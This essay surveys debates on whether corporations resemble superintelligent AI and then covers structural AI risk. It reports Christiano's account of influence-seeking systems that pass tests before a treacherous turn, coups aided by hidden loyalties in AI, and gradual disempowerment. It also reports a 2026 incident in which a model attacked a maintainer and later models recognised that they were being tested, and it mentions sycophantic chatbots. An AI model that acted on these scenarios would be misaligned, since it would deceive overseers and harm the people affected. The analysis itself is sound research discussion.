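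Others had made the comparison before Chiang and Stross. Norbert Wiener described organisations as machines in 1950, and the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers developed a fuller version in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover "very small" but argued that corporations are already intelligent agents with interests of their own. He pointed out that Apple had fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, to show that a large company is a different agent from even its most powerful member. In his gloomiest scenario, people lose their freedom but are no more at risk of extinction than chickens or dairy cows. He cited Vinge's singularity essay only as an example of the worry he was setting aside, and built his own argument from company law, economics and psychology.

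### The argument step by step

The comparison between companies and superintelligence goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous because it would disregard everything the goal leaves out.
2. A large company is also an artificial agent. It has goals, makes plans and can outlast everyone who works for it.
3. Its real goal is money, which leaves out most of what people care about.
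4. It resists correction by lobbying legislators and winning over regulators.
5. Companies are therefore already doing what people fear AI will do.
6. Technologists who fear AI are seeing their own companies in it, so their fear is no evidence of a real threat.

Chiang and Stross both defended something like the first five steps, and Chiang argued for the sixth. The third step is too strong, although directors often say that the law obliges them to maximise profit, and a Michigan court said in 1919 that a business exists primarily for its stockholders. Kuipers found legal scholars who think directors may also consider employees, customers and the environment, if they can justify this as good for shareholders in the long run. A company can therefore change how it pursues money, and sometimes how much priority it gives to money, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine can't change its goal.

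Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often wrote about AI risk, gave the sharpest reply to the sixth step in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted much of the comparison, agreeing that companies and superintelligent machines could both pursue a goal relentlessly while ignoring the rest of human values. But he could not see how this made the machines less likely. He wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody takes that as proof that fusion power is impossible.

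Alexander also pointed out that the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up later. Yudkowsky's papers of 2001 and 2004 support this, since they predate the companies' interest by a decade. Chiang may have been right about why the strawberry story appealed to Musk, but he did not explain where it came from. Several of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and had used AI only to illustrate them.

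Chiang's later versions of the argument are harder to dismiss. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) quotes his 2021 remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". His 2023 *New Yorker* essay, quoted in idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), described the real doomsday as "A.I.-supercharged corporations" ruining the environment and the working class for their shareholders. Chiang had treated AI as a distraction from corporate power in 2017, but by 2023 he was warning that AI would increase that power, an argument that does not depend on the sixth step.

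### What a company can't do

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, is the most detailed reply to the comparison. It grants that companies can do things that no individual can. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because they can divide the work. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than have its strongest player play for it. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* adds that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

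Extra staff can't make up for a lack of speed, because some steps in a project have to wait for others. If *s* is the share of the work that must be done one step at a time and *n* is the number of workers, the project takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n* of the time one person would need. When *s* is 0.2, a thousand workers finish about five times as fast as one, and a million are hardly any faster. But if each of the thousand thinks ten times as fast, they finish about fifty times as fast as one ordinary worker, because the sequential steps also speed up.

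Arbital lists other limits on companies. A company can't copy itself or redesign the brains of its staff. Its staff think no faster than the people at its rivals and regulators. Its employees also have interests of their own, so an executive may give up a profitable crime for fear of prison. Tobacco companies behaved terribly towards the public, but even their staff might have objected to a plan that would kill them.

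This reply assumes that people do the company's work. Stross noticed in 2017 that firms were keeping people only until software could do the job more efficiently. If the electricity company from the beginning of this history replaced its traders, lawyers and accountants with AI, it could react to prices faster than any regulator could read them, and run another thousand copies of its best lawyer for the price of the computing. It would also no longer have a trader who might feel ashamed about the unheated homes and call a journalist, and the software would call one only if someone had designed it to.

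Losing reluctant employees seems the most serious of these changes, because they restrained companies without any law requiring it. The limit on self-improvement weakens mainly at the companies that make AI. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the shorter research tasks its staff give them, so the company can improve part of its own thinking.

Competition is a more durable restraint than regulation. If every electricity company buys the same software, none becomes much faster than the others, though all become faster relative to the regulator. The directors and shareholders are still human and don't want to die, but they can restrain a company only if they understand what it is doing. In Gibson's *Neuromancer*, nobody can tell a firm's purchases from those of its AI, and a real auditor might one day have the same difficulty.

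### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

A company run by software might behave nothing like a paperclip machine. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, argue that large organisations don't have one goal that a machine could maximise. Their example is the War Production Board, which had to weigh the needs of the American armed forces against those of civilians during the Second World War. No formula could settle that trade-off, so officials at every level kept adjusting to one another. The objection is convincing for governments but less so for companies, which can express most of their choices in money.

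Farrell and the statistician Shalizi also disagree with Chiang and Stross about what a company is. They say markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, although people have long talked about them as if they were friendly or hostile minds. They call markets and bureaucracies social technologies, which let millions of strangers deal with one another by reducing a complicated world to simple categories. They place AI in the same group because a language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing into something people can query.

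Sorting things into simple categories gives some people power over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and they kept the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against a system that looked purely technical. The owner of an AI that scores loan applicants or ranks news could cheat people in a similar way while the AI works exactly as the owner wishes.

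Farrell and Shalizi begin with a historical claim: "Our debates about 'AI' grow out of 1990s science fiction." They have Vinge in mind, and they call it a scandal that his dream still shapes the discussion. The claim holds for one line of influence, since Yudkowsky recorded what he took from Vinge. But Wiener had explained in 1960 how a machine might ruin its owner by doing what he asked, and Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965. In the 1990s, these scientists' ideas gained a community and a name.

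Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a response to their paper, asks why only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, AI that works by itself, became famous. The other three, which involved networks and their users, closer links between people and computers, and improved brains, all left humans with a part to play. Its Marxist answer is that capitalism makes the products of human labour look like independent beings, so capitalism's leaders naturally believe in a machine that needs no people. A plainer explanation is that AI that works by itself has advanced much faster than brain implants or genetic enhancement, so it has given people more to discuss.

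The picture of a single superhuman machine has had political effects. Shortly after Donald Trump was elected to a second term, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person said it wouldn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. This is one anecdote, and the authors say the cuts had many causes. Still, it shows how someone who expects a machine to replace officials can lose interest in keeping them.

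Farrell had complained earlier about the subjects this picture displaces. In late 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an international summit on AI that concentrated on extinction and the technology's promise. Other subjects went to a side event called the AI Fringe. Farrell writes in *The Singularity is Nigh!* that the British technology thinker Rachel Coldicutt was meanwhile organising a "Fringe of the Fringe", where people could talk about communities, transparency and power.

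### Institutions enter the literature on AI risk

By then, AI risk researchers had been writing about institutions for several years. Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI, part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and Remco Zwetsloot was an affiliate there. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) noted that experts usually divided the dangers into misuse, where someone has bad intentions, and accidents, where a system does something unintended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, in which a technology changes people's situation so that even careful, well-meaning people make dangerous decisions.

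Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to call up their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped cause the war, though others dispute it. The trains ran properly and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would remain if one person had behaved better. If it would, the cause is structural, just as the steepness of a slope may explain an avalanche better than the last skier does.

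Zwetsloot and Dafoe also used the structural view to explain what looked like an accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched the brake off because they worried that a car that stopped too readily would look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More engineers might have helped, but it was engineers who had created the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remedies included regulation, legal liability and international agreements. The two wanted historians and social scientists to join the discussion, and they did not mention fiction.

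A month later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a different account in *What failure looks like* (2019). He rejected the "stereotyped image" of one malicious system that suddenly overpowers humanity, and expected trouble to come first from goals that are easy to measure. Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and its residents report 60% of them, so the police record 600. Good police work might prevent 100 crimes and lower the record to 540. Discouraging complaints until people report only 30% would lower it to 300. An AI that learns by trial and error to reduce the recorded figure will favour the second method, and the town will look safer than it is.

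Christiano thought the same would happen to profits, laws and people's reported satisfaction with life. People would notice problems with the measures and correct them for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to understand.

The second half of Christiano's account returns to machines with aims of their own. Training keeps whichever systems perform well. A system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, so a test can't easily distinguish it from one that just does its job. Such systems could spread through companies, police forces and armies, and stay useful until a war or a cyberattack made recovery impossible. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn with many machines instead of one, and with institutions that have come to depend on them. Christiano accepted that fast enough progress would bring events closer to the stereotype, but he thought the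 same basic problems would then arise inside an AI laboratory. He draws his comparisons from economics and ecology and mentions no works of fiction.

Kulveit and colleagues went further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, follows their argument, which doesn't require any machine to rebel, through three areas. People lose their jobs and then their say in economic decisions. Machine-made material, some of it manipulative, fills culture. Finally, the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no effective way for citizens to take part.

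The ending resembles Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which people can no longer overrule the computers that run their economy, but the argument as Jedlička presents it depends on labour, culture and the state.

Jedlička objects that the people in this scenario hardly resist. He says it includes only changes that reinforce the danger, although history is full of movements that reversed a trend. He also thinks people may react before the machines arrive, just as bank customers who hear a rumour can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. He calls this kind of upheaval a social singularity. Christiano had partly answered the objection by predicting that countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Resistance would also have to come early, because a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers.

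Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied similar reasoning to sudden seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to take over a state has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI could remove that need in three ways. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in software that an army or government later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and attack computer networks.

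In 2002 Bostrom had briefly described a small group controlling the first superintelligence, but here that is the main danger. An engineer who makes AI perfectly obedient may make a coup easier. The proposed remedies include limits on the orders an AI will accept, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access for several bodies at once. Farrell and Shalizi give reasons to doubt that rulers would gain so much. A government that frightens people into silence also loses the evidence it would need to train an AI to find dissidents, and junior officials can manipulate the documents the AI reads. These problems would matter less to someone who only wants to capture the capital than to a dictator who wants to understand the country.

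| | Chiang and Stross, 2017 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Christiano, 2019 | *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 | *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the machine? | People who found companies | Companies and states under pressure | Companies and governments | Companies and governments, step by step | A developer or state that a few people control |
| What is the source of danger? | Revenue as the real goal | Incentives to take risks | Goals chosen because they are measurable, then systems that seek influence | Institutions that no longer need people | Obedient AI with too few masters |
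| How fast does it come? | It is already here | In a sudden crisis or over years | Slowly, then perhaps suddenly | Gradually | Possibly very fast |
| What goes wrong? | Companies harm the public and weaken its regulators | A war, accident or monopoly that nobody planned | People can't steer society any more | People lose their influence for good | A few people seize a state |
| Who can fix it? | Regulators, and companies that see sense | Legislatures, courts and treaties | Researchers, and reformers while they still understand the system | Citizens, while institutions still need them | Lawmakers, auditors and people who share control |

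### Why this took so long

Earlier writers had paid some attention to institutions. Vinge wrote about competition, Bostrom about world tyranny, and Yudkowsky about who should choose a superintelligence's goals. But they mostly left out the ordinary company that uses obedient AI to enrich itself, and the slow damage that many such companies could do together.

Their reading explains some of this. Yudkowsky says his childhood books taught him to despise regulators. But Bostrom, who read hardly any science fiction, also passed over ordinary companies. The way the literature changed also counts against reading as the main cause, because people with different training saw different dangers. Zwetsloot, Dafoe and Christiano argued from political science, economics and machine learning, and nothing shows that Chiang and Stross, who were outsiders, persuaded them.

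Libertarian politics explains the Extropians, who wanted private firms to replace the state, better than it explains anyone else. Chiang saw the same attitude in the imaginary AI that asks who is going to stop it. Libertarian politics can't explain Bostrom, who wanted an international security system with the power to use force.

A simpler explanation for Bostrom's omission is his definition of existential risk, which excludes most corporate wrongdoing. That priority was defensible but made it easy to overlook that many small, recoverable losses might add up to a permanent one. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they might, using Bostrom's own standard.

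Money may have helped keep the priority in place. Grba points out that technology industry money helped establish the institutes that study existential risk, and he accuses some of them of helping companies spread speculation about AI. Researchers who depend on such donors might hesitate to describe them as the danger. But funding can't explain what people wrote on mailing lists in the 1990s, before the donors took an interest.

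The early writers may also have left corporate power to people who already studied it, such as economists and labour historians. Farrell and Shalizi note that the social sciences grew out of the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution. That would have worked if those scholars had been studying AI, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe found in 2019 that social scientists, apart from some economists, had been slow to pay attention to it. As a result, neither group paid much attention to companies that use advanced AI.

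The lack of real systems to study best explains the timing. In 2001 no company had an AI powerful enough to change a society. By 2017 software was choosing what billions of people saw online, and within two years critics and AI researchers were writing about incentives. But people could have seen the problem earlier. Wiener described it in 1950 with almost nothing to observe, and Brunner described it in a novel in 1975.

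### What 2026 has shown

There is now some evidence for both threat models. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute examined a July test in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it repeated the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

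This is a small example of what the rogue model predicts, in which a capable system does harm its makers didn't want, even though it knows the act is harmful. It also weakens Farrell and Shalizi's claim that seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. A system may have no desires and still choose and carry out a series of steps against a stranger. The test did not involve a superintelligence or a plan to take over the world. Newer models from the same company attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they didn't think they were in a test.

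The institutional model has more everyday evidence, such as the software that employers buy to screen job applicants and landlords buy to raise rents. The makers of the most powerful systems also answer to very few people. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, October 2026) describes the arrangements at one of them. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of Anthropic's board. On almost all other matters, the seven founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company of their own.

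That structure doesn't fit Chiang's picture of a company that serves only its shareholders, because it lets the founders and trustees put safety ahead of profit. It also lets them make decisions that affect everyone without anyone else's consent, the kind of concentration of power that worries people who study AI-enabled coups. The founders lose their control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it. So far, this is evidence about who could stop a mistake, not evidence that anyone has abused the power.

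Some problems belong to both models. Schneier on Security separates AI's technological problems from its capitalist ones. The capitalist problems include the fair sharing of energy costs and the use of publishers' work without payment. The technological ones include chatbots that flatter their users and answer confidently without evidence, though the essay says developers choose to train models to please people in this way. An engineer could train a model to flatter less, but a company that profits when users come back has a reason to keep the flattery.
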